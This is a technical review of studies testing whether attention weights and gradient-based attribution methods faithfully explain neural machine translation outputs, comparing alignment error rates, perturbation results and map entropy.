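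Ghader and Monz, in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention weights with human alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. They trained two recurrent systems, only one of which feeds the decoder's earlier attention results into the next step. The alignment error rate (AER) was 37 with this feedback and 60 without it. GIZA++, a program that aligns words but doesn't translate, scored 31. The system with feedback also translated better, which might suggest that weights closer to human alignments improve translation.

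The results for individual parts of speech don't support such a simple rule. In the system with feedback, nouns had weights closer to the human alignments than verbs did, yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. On average, 68% of the weight for a noun fell on its aligned source words, against 49% for a verb and 36% for a particle such as *off* or *'s*. Of the weight for verbs that fell elsewhere, 16% went to adverbs and negation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. Ghader and Monz conclude that the system needs this context to translate verbs and that the departures from alignment are useful.

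The decoder could plausibly use subjects and negation that fall outside the alignment. However, punctuation received 14% of the weight outside the alignment for verbs and 28% for conjunctions, and a comma is unlikely to supply meaning. Verbs could also be easy to predict for another reason, such as a helpful prefix. The comparison shows that good predictions don't require weights that match alignments, but it can't show that the decoder used the other words it weighted.

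### Changing the weights and keeping the word

In 2019, Moradi and colleagues had a German–English system translate text, producing 139,465 tokens, including punctuation and end-of-sentence markers. For each token, they altered the attention weights at that step only and checked whether the system still produced the same token. They left the rest of the translation unchanged so that errors could not accumulate.

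| Alteration | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights so that another position comes first | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
| Any of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the largest weight and even out the others | 86% | 86% |

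The fourth row gives their main result. For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, at least one of three contradictory sets of weights led the system to choose the same word. In one case, the system normally produced *accessible* with most of the weight on *verfügbar*, but it still produced *accessible* when they took all the weight from *verfügbar* and put most of it on *alle*. They argue that if two contradictory explanations fit the same decision, neither can justify it. They also note that the percentages are minimum figures, since other sets of weights might have preserved more words.

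The end-of-sentence marker survived in 94% of cases, so a developer who looks at the weights at the last step to find out why a system stopped too early will probably be misled. This fault is common in these systems and leaves part of the source untranslated. Among content words, *bit* survived in 88% of cases, *thank* in 83% and *states* in 73%. These words belong to stock phrases, so the prefix or their frequency may be enough to produce them.

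### What an unchanged word proves

An unchanged word shows that the decoder did not need those particular weights to choose it, but the highlighted source word may still have had an effect. The probability of *accessible* could have fallen from 0.95 to 0.40 without any other word overtaking it, and a count of unchanged words would miss the drop. A source word's vector can also include information from nearby words. In the German sentence, *alle* stands directly before *verfügbar*, so its vector may contain much of what the decoder needs to write *accessible*.

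A changed word is also hard to interpret, because equal weights produce a mixture that the decoder may never have received in training. The word may have changed because of that unusual mixture rather than the loss of a particular source word.

Still, the table has some good evidence for attention, at least on content words. Removing the largest weight changed 85% of them, while keeping only the largest weight preserved 83%. So for most content words, the decoder depends on the top-weighted position and can usually produce the same word from it alone. This supports treating that position as useful, but it isn't evidence for the ranking of the positions below it.

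The test grew out of a wider argument about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that text classifiers often keep their decisions when given very different attention weights, and concluded that the weights should not be trusted. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disagreed. As Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar recount in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), one of their objections was that a classifier may not need attention, in which case altering the weights reveals little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to altering weights separately for each example. They instead trained whole models to use attention weights far from the original ones, and these models were less accurate.

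The first objection is much weaker in translation, where removing all attention changed every content word. The second applies better. Moradi and colleagues counted a word as unchanged if any of three alterations preserved it, and the alteration could differ from word to word, so no single alternative mechanism produced all the unchanged words. Their result is a fair reason to doubt that a heatmap is the only possible account of one prediction, but it gives little reason to conclude that attention is irrelevant to what the system does.

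### Training a system to depend on its weights

The 2021 study counts words that change instead of words that stay the same, so higher figures are better. A word passes only if it changes under all three tests: removing the largest weight, making the weights equal, and shuffling them (where a change in any of several shuffles is enough). In an ordinary German–English system, 76% of content words and 32% of function words passed, compared with 78% and 33% in a Czech–English system. The other 24% and 68% in the German–English system stayed the same under at least one test, much as in 2019.

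Results differed widely by part of speech. In German–English, numbers passed in 84% of cases and particles in 13%. Ghader and Monz also found that numbers had the largest share of attention weight on their aligned words and particles the smallest. The two studies used different systems and measures, so their agreement is reasonable evidence that attention is more informative for some kinds of words than for others.

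Moradi and colleagues then tried to make the weights more faithful by changing the training. Their training loss is

ordinary loss + log P(original word | altered weights),

and training tries to make it as small as possible. The second term falls when the system stops producing its original word under altered weights. They had to train the system normally first, because it learned poorly when the new term was present from the start. With the new term, the pass rates in German–English rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words. BLEU rose slightly as well, from 24.85 to 25.21, and in Czech–English from 19.68 to 20.4.

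The scores come from the same alterations that the system met in training, so some improvement was expected. But a Czech–English system trained only with shuffled weights also reacted more to equal weights, which it hadn't met in training, and the share of function words that changed rose from 48% to 97%. A more basic limitation is that the method doesn't explain the original system but produces a new one that depends more on attention, even for words like *to* that the prefix can often predict. That may be worthwhile for someone building a system, but it won't tell a developer why an existing system made a mistake.

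They also tested whether concentrating the weights on fewer words would help. Training the model to do this roughly halved the spread of the weights in German–English, as measured by entropy, but the pass rate for content words stayed at 76%, and in Czech–English it fell from 78% to 73%. Concentrated weights make a heatmap easier to read but evidently don't make it more faithful.

### Weighting by vector norms

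A further problem is that the weights multiply vectors of very different lengths. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of one attention head as

α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + α_m f(x_m),

where x_j is the vector that arrives from source position j and f(x_j) is what the head makes of it before mixing. They propose to score each position by the length of the whole term, ‖α_j f(x_j)‖, rather than by α_j alone. Suppose the end-of-sentence marker has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while *verfügbar* has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2. Attention ranks the marker first, but *verfügbar* contributes 0.6 to the mixture against 0.06 for the marker.

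The numbers in this example are invented, but real models show the same pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, gave large weights to separator marks and commas, whose vectors were short. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. In their German–English translation system, the end-of-sentence marker also tended to have a large weight and a short vector.

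This method ignores the direction of the vectors, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even if they cancel each other out. The score also covers only the attention step within one layer, and tracing contributions through all the layers requires additional methods.

Kobayashi and colleagues extracted alignments from both kinds of score, averaging over five trained systems. They found another off-by-one pattern. When the decoder has just received *a* and is about to predict *student*, the early layers put most weight on *ein*, which corresponds to *a*, and the later layers on *Schüler*, which corresponds to *student*. So they calculated AER in two ways, linking the highest-scoring source word at each step either to the word about to be predicted or to the word just received. It is unclear whether the same thing happened in Koehn and Knowles's German–English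 system, because that system was recurrent and had no such stack of decoder layers to compare.

The choice of layer strongly affects AER. With ordinary weights linked to the predicted word, AER averaged 68.4 over all the layers but was 47.7 in the best one. Without human alignments to identify a good layer, the obvious candidate is the one with the largest contributions. For the word just received, this layer was the best one, and its AER of 25.0 beat the gradient-based alignments of Ding and colleagues. For the predicted word, its AER was 83.0, so someone who wants to explain predictions can't rely on this rule.

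### Why weights pile up on the last token

Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied the purpose of the large attention weights at the end of the source sentence. In their German–English Transformer, the source position with the largest weight was often the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. For predicted words, links to these two positions accounted for 60.6% of all alignment errors in the best layer. One of the two positions had a vector of almost zero length, but which one varied across five training runs.

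The decoder adds the output of cross-attention to a vector that represents the prefix. If most of the weight sits on a position whose vector is nearly zero, such as the marker, cross-attention adds almost nothing from the source, and the prediction rests mainly on the prefix.

To check this, they measured how much the source and the prefix each contributed to the target word. They added a little noise to all the source embeddings, left the prefix unchanged, and recorded the variance of the target word's probability. Then they did the same for the prefix. In their main example, the prefix contributed heavily to *gentlemen*, for which gradients highlighted *ladies*, and to *by*, for which they highlighted *begin*. Both words also had large weights on the final tokens. The first of the three pieces into which the system splits the surname *Burtone* depended almost entirely on the source.

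They demonstrate the link between weights and contributions mostly on this one sentence. Over the whole test set, they report that more than half the weight fell on the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions, 24% of nouns, 12.4% of verbs and 9.4% of determiners. Prepositions fit the idea well, but determiners fit it less well, given that *the* survived altered attention in 82% of cases in the 2019 test by Moradi and colleagues. The two systems had different architectures, so this may not be a contradiction, but it suggests that "function words" is too broad a category for predicting how attention behaves.

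According to the title of their paper, attention weights fail at alignment but "largely explain" predictions. They mainly explain how much the system used the source, and much less which source word it used. A large weight on the full stop before *gentlemen* is a wrong alignment, but it correctly indicates that the source contributed little.

They also show how to get better alignments, by setting the weights on the final tokens to zero and taking the largest one that remains. In addition, they can give more influence to the heads whose value vectors have larger gradients. The table gives the AER for the best layer:

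| Method | Linked to the word being predicted | Linked to the word just received |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Vector norms | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Weights without the final tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Weights without the final tokens, heads weighted | 38.5 | 22.1 |

The last figure is close to the 21.0 that GIZA++ achieves on these sentences. But every method scores far better when linked to the word the decoder has just received, which is already in the prefix and no longer has to be chosen. Ferrando and Costa-jussà raise this objection themselves and use the predicted word in their analysis. Masking has a similar drawback. It reveals the source word with the next-highest weight after the full stop, which improves AER, but it hides the sign that the decoder was hardly using the source. For *gentlemen*, the masked map would look more plausible but be less faithful.

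### Value zeroing

Vector norms cover the attention step, but the layer then processes the mixture further, and most of an encoder's parameters are in that later processing. Value zeroing, introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, therefore compares the altered and original vectors at the end of the layer, using the score 1 − cos(altered vector, original vector).

If the original vector is (3, 4) and blanking one word turns it into (4, 3), the cosine between the two is 24/25 and the score is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If blanking another word turns it into (−4, 3), which is at right angles to the original, the score is 1. If blanking a word only makes the vector longer, the score is 0.

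Value zeroing blanks only a word's value because the keys and queries also depend on the input vectors. Removing the word's whole vector would redistribute the attention weights over the other words, and the score would combine the loss of the word with the effects of this redistribution. One can also apply value zeroing to cross-attention by blanking the value of a source position and measuring how much the decoder's vector changes direction.

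The evaluation used 4,276 English sentences in which one word decides a grammatical choice, half of them for testing. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", *pictures* determines that the missing word is *do* rather than *does*. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time even without extra training, so it must have been using these deciding words. Value zeroing gave them a larger share of the total score in every layer than the other methods that measure mixing between positions, and raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

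A second test compared each method's scores with how much blanking out a word lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is essentially prediction difference. The rank correlation was 0.26 for value zeroing, 0.19 for vector norms and −0.10 for raw attention weights. With further training on the task, value zeroing reached 0.31. All of these correlations are weak, and one would expect value zeroing to agree with prediction difference better than attention does, because both work by removal. Computing the prediction difference itself is a better way to find out how much a source word affected the probability of *accessible*. Value zeroing is more useful for finding the layer in which a word's information arrives, which a single removal at the input cannot reveal.

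## Agreement with human word alignments: the 2019 saliency study

Attention weights, gradients and word removal all pick out a top source word for each target word, so researchers can compare any of them with the word links people draw between two sentences. Ding and colleagues did this in 2019 for attention and two gradient scores, partly because someone translating with software may need to know which source word the system is translating before the sentence is finished, and programs such as GIZA++ usually run only afterwards. They also wanted to challenge the common view that neural systems, particularly Transformers, do not learn word alignments that people can recognize.

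### Scores on human translations

Ding and colleagues trained 18 systems, using three architectures to translate in both directions between English and each of German, French and Romanian. The architectures were a recurrent network, a Transformer and a convolutional network, which computes the vector for each position from a window of neighbouring positions. The study followed the data set-up of Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero's *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019), with 1.9 million training sentence pairs for German, 1.1 million for French and 0.4 million for Romanian. The test sets had 508, 447 and 248 hand-aligned pairs, respectively.

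For each target word they linked the source word with the highest score. They tested gradient norm and gradient × input, each with and without SmoothGrad. They also averaged the attention weights over noisy copies of the input, as a check on whether noise alone improves any score. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER) for German–English under forced decoding, where lower is better:

| Score | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
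|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention weights, smoothed | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient norm | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient norm, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient × input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

On the same sentences, fast-align scores 28.4 and GIZA++ 21.0, where lower is better. Ding and colleagues' best result from a translation system, 27.3, is slightly better than fast-align's but worse than GIZA++'s. They obtained it without training any extra parameters, which is good evidence that the convolutional system had learned which words correspond. Zenkel and colleagues did slightly better, with 26.6, but they added an attention layer to a Transformer and trained it, so their links partly describe the added layer.

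The attention score for the Transformer is probably too pessimistic, because Ding and colleagues used the weights of the last layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, measured every layer of a six-layer German–English Transformer and found an AER of 94.0 in the last layer but 54.0 in the fourth. (This paper is separate from the 2020 evaluation of explanation methods, though they share some researchers.) A fairer baseline would narrow the gap with saliency but not close it, since the best layer in the system of Kobayashi and colleagues scored 47.7 for the predicted word, well behind the 36.4 for saliency.

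Ding and colleagues also combined the links from the two directions of each language pair. For the convolutional systems with smoothed gradient × input, this lowered AER to 22.3 for German, 8.5 for French and 27.2 for Romanian, compared with 21.4, 5.9 and 27.9 for GIZA++. These figures are impressive for word alignment, but the combined links come from two separate systems, one for each direction, so they don't explain a prediction by either.

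### What smoothing changed

Smoothing lowered the AER of gradient × input by about 6 points on the convolutional system, 16 on the recurrent one and 41 on the Transformer. Without smoothing, the Transformer's AER was 77.7, much worse than the 53.0 Li and colleagues got on German–English with a crude aligner that relies only on how often two words occur in the same sentence pairs. Smoothing with noise didn't improve attention's AER in any of the three German–English systems, so the benefit depends on what is averaged.

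In one sentence pair, the unsmoothed Transformer gradient gave the German *wir* a very low score for the English *we*, but with smoothing *wir* came first. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is so nonlinear that its gradient at a single point poorly represents how it behaves more broadly. That is plausible, but the unsmoothed gradient may still accurately measure the effect of very small changes to *wir*. Smoothing measures the effect of larger changes instead, and the result happens to be much closer to a human alignment.

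In the same sentence, too little noise left the map nearly as erratic as before, and too much made the links almost random. There was no hand-aligned development set, so Ding and colleagues tuned the noise level on 30 of the 508 German–English test sentences, using the Transformer. They chose σ = 0.15 and 30 copies, and marked the scores that this tuning affected.

Tuning on test sentences makes the 36.4 for smoothed gradient × input a little optimistic, but it can't account for most of the improvement. Ding and colleagues used the same settings for the other systems without further tuning, and smoothing lowered AER from 69.1 to 29.7 on the English–French Transformer.

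### Does the sign matter?

Ding and colleagues prefer a signed score because of words like *nur*, which counted against the prediction of *should* but still had a high gradient norm. Their saliency maps for this example come from the convolutional system, with smoothing applied to both scores. Gradient norm gave *nur* high scores for several other English words too, whereas gradient × input gave it negative or small positive scores throughout. Ding and colleagues accept that an unsigned score is good enough for analysing errors.

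In German–English, smoothed gradient × input beat smoothed gradient norm by 13 points on the convolutional system and 8 on the recurrent one, but the two tied on the Transformer. Neither method was consistently better on the Transformer across the six translation directions. Gradient norm did better in three, gradient × input did better in two (once by only 0.1), and they tied in the other.

Ding and colleagues don't explain this, but an invented example suggests a reason. Suppose the correct source word has signed scores of 5, −4, 5 and 2 at four nearby points, and another word has 1, 1, −1 and −1. At the second point, the correct word ranks below the other word by signed score (−4 against 1) but above it by size (4 against 1). Averaged over all four points, the correct word ranks first by both signed score (2 against 0) and size (4 against 1).

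If gradients on the Transformer often change sign like this, a signed score should do very badly without smoothing, and it did. Smoothing would then correct the sign changes and help both scores with saturated words like *wir*. Gradient norm can still go wrong on words like *nur*, but gradient × input loses some information when positive and negative values cancel out, so these disadvantages may roughly balance.

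However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign, because gradient × input also multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Isolating it would require comparing gradient × input with its absolute value.

### Scores on the systems' own translations

All the figures above come from human translations that the systems were forced to follow. Ding and colleagues thought it best to have people align the systems' own translations, but this was too expensive, so they aligned them automatically in both directions. They counted links found in both directions as sure and links found in only one as possible.

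The results for German–English were mostly better than under forced decoding. Smoothed gradient × input scored 13.7 on the convolutional system, 20.5 on the recurrent one and 26.6 on the Transformer, while attention scored 27.4, 33.6 and 50.2. Ding and colleagues suggest that the systems are more confident about their own words and produce more literal translations, which are easier to align. The reference may also be easier to match, because AER doesn't penalize possible links and every disagreement between the two automatic alignments creates some. Ghader and Monz report that only 9% of links in the hand-made German–English set are possible links. Comparing methods within this experiment is therefore safer than comparing its scores with those for forced decoding.

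Li and colleagues ran the better test on a small scale by having people align a Chinese–English Transformer's own translations of 200 sentences. They compared prediction difference with fast-align and with an alignment model they trained on the Transformer's internal vectors, with fast-align's output as the training labels.

| Method | AER, human translations | AER, the system's own translations |
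|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 41.8 | 20.4 |
| Trained alignment model | 38.9 | 29.8 |
| fast-align | 36.6 | 25.2 |

Prediction difference ranked last on the human translations and first on the system's own. The two columns use different translations and different links, so only the rankings are comparable, and 200 sentences in one direction is a small sample. Still, the reversal is a serious problem for evaluations that use forced decoding. Prediction difference describes what the system does, and on a human translation it is often applied to words to which the system assigns low probability. Li and colleagues also found that AER generally fell as the probability of the target word rose. Fast-align doesn't use the translation system, so its alignments don't depend on whether the system would have chosen the word.

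The study also tested different ways of removing a word. Replacing it with one random word from the vocabulary gave an AER of 44.9 on the human translations. Averaging over 50 random words gave 41.7, almost the same as the 41.8 for a zero embedding. The zero embedding seems an adequate stand-in for a missing word, at least for picking the top word, perhaps because training with dropout had already exposed the system to zeros.

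### Words that no annotator would link

AER can penalize a method for highlighting a word that determines tense, as it can with pronouns that determine gender. For example, the German *Ich fahre morgen nach Berlin* can be translated as "I will drive to Berlin tomorrow". The verb *fahre* is in the present tense, and only *morgen* ("tomorrow") places the trip in the future. An annotator would link *morgen* to *tomorrow* and probably *fahre* to *will*. If an attribution method ranks *morgen* first for *will*, AER counts an error, even though *morgen* may well be the reason the translation uses the future tense.

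In an example from Li and colleagues, the Chinese word *hé*, which usually means "and", is part of the name of the navigator Zheng He. Their Transformer translated it correctly, while an older statistical system wrote "and". They attribute this success partly to the surname *Zheng*, which the Transformer had already written in the English translation. A faithful explanation of *He* should then include *Zheng*, but a word alignment can't show this because it has no links between English words.

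To find out how much this matters, they computed the prediction difference for every source word and every prefix word. They called a target word source-driven if the largest value belonged to a source word, and prefix-driven otherwise. About 70% of target words were source-driven. In German–English, prediction difference had an AER of 33.9 on source-driven words and 65.2 on prefix-driven ones.

This suggests that much of the disagreement with human alignments arises where the source had less influence. The division is slightly circular, because prediction difference both sorts the words and supplies the links. A target word could end up in the prefix-driven group because prediction difference missed its correct source word. But fast-align, which was not used to sort the words, also did worse on the prefix-driven ones (38.5 against 22.6), so they are probably harder for any method to align.

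### What an alignment score can test

Ding and colleagues name three possible causes of a bad score. The system may not have learned the correspondence between the words, the attribution method may have failed to recover it, or the alignment may be ambiguous. They could not tell these causes apart. For example, the Transformer had the worst attention scores of the three architectures, although they think it translated better than the recurrent system. The Transformer may rely less on individual source words, or its use of them may be harder to recover.

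Because of the ambiguity, Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, and suggest simpler tasks with a clear correct answer. This advice is consistent with their paper, although its main results are alignment scores, because they mainly wanted to show that good alignments can be extracted from these systems, and AER is the right measure for that.

A low AER does not establish faithfulness either. Fast-align and GIZA++ don't use the translation system, yet in the German–English table fast-align has a lower AER than 17 of the 18 scores, and GIZA++ has a lower AER than all 18. If AER measured faithfulness, the best explanation of a neural network would come from a program that makes no use of the network. Li and colleagues had a similar worry about their trained alignment model. It imitates fast-align, so a developer who used it to understand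 the network might learn mostly about fast-align.

The best argument for keeping alignment as a check is that bad links often accompany bad translations. Li and colleagues gave the system the preceding words of the human translation, used prediction difference to link the next human word to a source word, and recorded whether the system ranked that human word first. In Chinese–English, the system preferred a different word in 35% of cases when the link was correct and 49% when it was wrong. In German–English, the figures were 24% and 36%.

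They interpret this as evidence that alignment errors are likely to lead to translation errors. Alternatively, the system may be uncertain about some words, and this uncertainty may both distort the attribution scores and lead to translation errors. In either case, a wrong link is a useful but weak warning for a developer, because in both language pairs the system still ranked the human translator's word first in more than half of the cases with a wrong link.

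In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared the cross-attention of systems that transcribe or translate speech with saliency maps from attribution methods, rather than with human alignments. They found that attention captured only about 50% of the relevance of the input. This comparison avoids the ambiguity of human links but is only as reliable as the saliency maps. Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) object that human alignments only approximate how a system translates and may not match the flow of information inside it.

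### Sharp maps can be wrong

A different way to judge an attribution map is by its sharpness, which requires no human links. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m),

where p₁ to p_m are the shares of the total score that go to the m source words. Entropy is 0 if one word gets everything and highest if all words get equal shares. Sharp maps are easier to read, and since most target words have only one aligned source word, one might expect them to be more accurate too.

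Ding and colleagues measured entropy for their German–English systems. The table gives it under forced decoding, with the AER from the earlier table in brackets:

| Score | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 2.09 (38.5) | 1.75 (42.8) | 1.73 (53.4) |
| Gradient × input | 1.36 (33.1) | 1.63 (47.5) | 1.91 (77.7) |
| Gradient × input, smoothed | 1.89 (27.3) | 2.54 (31.4) | 2.76 (36.4) |

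The Transformer has the sharpest attention of the three systems and the worst alignments. Ding and colleagues infer that its attention more often concentrates in the wrong place, which fits the large weights that Ferrando and Costa-jussà later found on final full stops and end-of-sentence markers. Smoothing gradient × input flattened the maps in all three systems and improved the alignments. If the logarithms are natural, the smoothed Transformer map has the same entropy as an even spread over about 16 words, while the entropy of its attention matches an even spread over fewer than 6. The top word is still correct much more often in the smoothed map than in the attention.

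Flatter maps are not generally better either. Doubling the noise raised entropy further in all three systems, and at high noise levels the links in the example sentence were almost random. On the convolutional system, unsmoothed gradient × input was both sharper and more accurate than attention. Entropy measures only how concentrated a map is, not whether it highlights the right words.

Ghader and Monz found that attention for nouns tended to be concentrated, and that its entropy correlated well with its distance from human alignments. They therefore suggest using entropy to estimate how closely attention matches alignment for nouns. For verbs, entropy had little relation to how well the system predicted the word.

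Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, is more optimistic. He compared three sizes of a Transformer called T5 and found that the larger ones translated better and had sharper attention, with average entropy falling from 0.320 to 0.273. Sharper attention also agreed more closely with the links from fast-align, and he takes this as a sign that sharper attention is easier to interpret.

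However, some of the correlation is built into his agreement score, which is the average attention weight on the linked words. If attention is spread evenly over 20 words, every link gets a weight of 0.05, no matter how good the model is, so a high score is possible only when attention is sharp. He acknowledges that neither low entropy nor close agreement guarantees a good translation.

### Replacing alignment with grammatical agreement

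Ding and Koehn, two of the three researchers behind the 2019 study, followed their own advice in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021). They tested models that predict the next word of an English text. After "the consultant that loves the parents", for example, the verb should be singular because of *consultant*. The explanation passes if *consultant* scores higher than *parents* when the model predicts a singular verb, or if *parents* scores higher when the model wrongly predicts a plural one.

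The second rule improves on word alignment because its correct answer depends on what the model did, while a human alignment stays the same whether the system translates well or badly. But Ding and Koehn had to replace the model's last layer with one that predicts only number or gender, so that the scores would not reflect other reasons for choosing a verb. The test also ignores every word that isn't one of the competing nouns.

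In newspaper sentences, a Transformer's explanations passed in 55% of cases with plain gradients, 73% with integrated gradients and 84% with SmoothGrad, all multiplied by the input. For a recurrent model, integrated gradients passed slightly more often than SmoothGrad, at 82% against 78%. So smoothing also helps outside translation and word alignment, but the best method depends on the model.

They then tested faithfulness by replacing nouns with others of the same number or gender, such as *nun* with *woman*, and checking whether the scores stayed similar. This assumes the model treats both versions the same way. For the recurrent model on constructed sentences like the one about the consultant, SmoothGrad made the explanations far more plausible, raising the pass rate in the first test from 30% to 95%. But it did not make them more faithful by this measure, since the correlation between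 the scores before and after replacement was about 0.49 with SmoothGrad and 0.53 with plain gradients.

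## Deleting the highlighted words: the 2019 word-importance study

Unlike tests based on word alignment or grammatical agreement, a removal test doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which word should matter. If the highlighted words matter, deleting them should harm the translation more than deleting other words would. He et al. (2019) ran this test on Transformers and recurrent systems, using BLEU to measure the damage.

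### Ranking the words of a whole sentence

He and colleagues wanted one ranking of source words for the whole sentence, not separate highlights for each target word. They used integrated gradients, with 300 points and a baseline of zero embeddings, to score each source word's contribution to each word of the system's own translation, then added up each source word's scores. If *verfügbar* scores 0.6 for *accessible*, 0.1 for *to* and −0.1 for *make*, its total is 0.6. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so a word that strongly supports one target word and counts strongly against another may end up near the bottom of the ranking. Finally, they converted the totals into shares that add up to 1, which doesn't change their order.

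They compared this ranking with random words, random content words (mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives), the most frequent words in the training data (leaving out the top 50), and attention. For attention, they used the last layer of the Transformer and scored each source word by its largest weight over all target words, which worked better than summing the weights.

There were three ways of damaging the sentence:

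- Deletion takes the selected words out.
- Masking replaces their embeddings with zeros but keeps their places.
- Grammatical replacement swaps each word for another of the same part of speech. For example, *für alle verfügbar machen* might become *für alle grün machen* ("make green for everyone"), which is grammatical but makes little sense.

The system then translated the damaged sentence from scratch. The more BLEU fell, the better the ranking.

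### How much the translations suffered

On the Chinese–English Transformer, perturbing the five words ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than perturbing five random words, and by about 1 point more than perturbing the five ranked highest by attention. Integrated gradients performed best under all three types of perturbation. Choosing content words or frequent words was only slightly better than choosing at random, but frequent words were worse than random under masking.

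The remaining experiments used only masking, which did less damage than deletion but more than replacement. Masking the words chosen by integrated gradients again did the most damage, and masking random words did the least, on a recurrent Chinese–English system and on Transformers for five other translation directions. With five words masked, BLEU fell by 55% on the Chinese–English Transformer and by 64% on the recurrent system.

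This is good evidence that integrated gradients find words the translation needs. Their margin of about 1 BLEU over attention is less convincing, because the attention weights came from the last layer, which may have been a poor choice. The layer-by-layer alignment scores showed that the last layer can be far worse than a middle one. Alignment error is a different measure, but a better layer might well have reduced the gap.

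BLEU is also a slightly odd way to measure an explanation, since it compares the translation with a human reference, not with the system's original output. Suppose the system produced *available* where the reference has *accessible*. Masking *verfügbar* might change *available* to something else, but the translation would lose no matching word at that position. The test therefore favours source words behind the parts of a translation that match the reference, although developers mostly want to explain errors.

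He and colleagues also looked at which kinds of words ranked highly. In Chinese–English, nouns were 38.3% of the source words and received 40.7% of the total importance. In English–Japanese, punctuation marks were 9.6% of the words and received 12.0%. He and colleagues suggest this is because punctuation separates groups of words that the system has to reorder for Japanese. Chinese words with two or more English counterparts were 8.7% of the words and received 14.6% of the importance. This is partly a result of the method, which adds scores over target words and so favours a source word that several of them depend on.

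### One word or several

The method that He and colleagues call erasure ranks words by how far BLEU falls when each is masked alone. It did better than integrated gradients when one word was masked, but worse when two or more were. Unlike integrated gradients, erasure also needs a human translation to compute BLEU.

Erasure is almost guaranteed to win when the test masks one word, because it ranks words by how much damage masking each one alone does. When the test masks several words, the combined loss may differ from the sum of the separate losses. For example, masking *Staaten* in *Vereinigten Staaten* ("United States") might lower BLEU by 5 points, masking *Vereinigten* by 4, and masking *Klima* ("climate") elsewhere in the sentence by 3. Masking either of the first two words already spoils "United States", so masking both might lower BLEU by only 6 points, while masking *Staaten* and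 *Klima* would lower it by 8. Erasure would still choose *Staaten* and *Vereinigten*. It can also miss redundant words such as *she* and *her*.

Integrated gradients follow a path along which all the source words fade together. A word's score therefore partly reflects its effect when the other words are weak, which probably makes the score a better guide to combinations of words. He and colleagues did not test this explanation. They consider it computationally infeasible to search for the best combination, and a 20-word sentence has 15,504 possible combinations of five words. A developer who wants to know about one particular word should still mask it.

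### Words the system failed to translate

Translation systems sometimes skip part of the source sentence. He and colleagues reasoned that a skipped word should contribute little to the output, so the words with the lowest scores should include the skipped ones. They asked ten native speakers of Chinese to compare 500 Chinese sentences with the Transformer's English translations and mark the words it had failed to translate. At least two speakers checked each pair. The speakers found 553 untranslated words in 178 of the sentences.

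The table gives the F1 score for flagging the lowest-ranked words. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged words that the annotators marked, with recall, the share of marked words that the method flagged. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% | Lowest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasure | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

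I would not want to call 0.248 accurate, and neither do He and colleagues.

If precision and recall were equal, three out of four flagged words would have been false alarms, and the method would have missed three out of four skipped words. Words that need no translation are a likely source of false alarms. In Chinese–English, 17.6% of source words had no aligned English word, and integrated gradients gave them less than their share of importance. A low score could mark either a particle that English rightly omits or a noun that the system failed to translate.

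Erasure also has a problem with words that the system translated correctly but not in the reference's wording. Masking such a word might not lower BLEU, in which case erasure ranks it alongside the skipped words. This may explain part of erasure's lower score.

Despite the low figures, this test is in some ways better evidence than the loss of BLEU. It leaves the sentence intact, and the annotators recorded what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human-made answers encode what a model ought to do therefore has much less force here than against word alignments.

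### From the sentence to one target word

A ranking for the whole sentence does not show whether the highlights for any one target word are right. Suppose a method gives these scores:

| | *we* | *accessible* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wir* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *verfügbar* | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Swapping the two columns makes *wir* the top word for *accessible* and *verfügbar* the top word for *we*. These highlights are absurd, but the row totals and the loss of BLEU stay the same. A good result in the study by He and colleagues therefore supports the row totals of an attribution map, but not its columns.

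Testing a column requires the probability of its target word. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures for this purpose. They designed them for text classifiers, but the definitions carry over easily. If H is the set of highlighted source words for the target word y, and the prefix stays in place,

comprehensiveness = P(y | all source words) − P(y | all source words except H)

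sufficiency = P(y | all source words) − P(y | only H).

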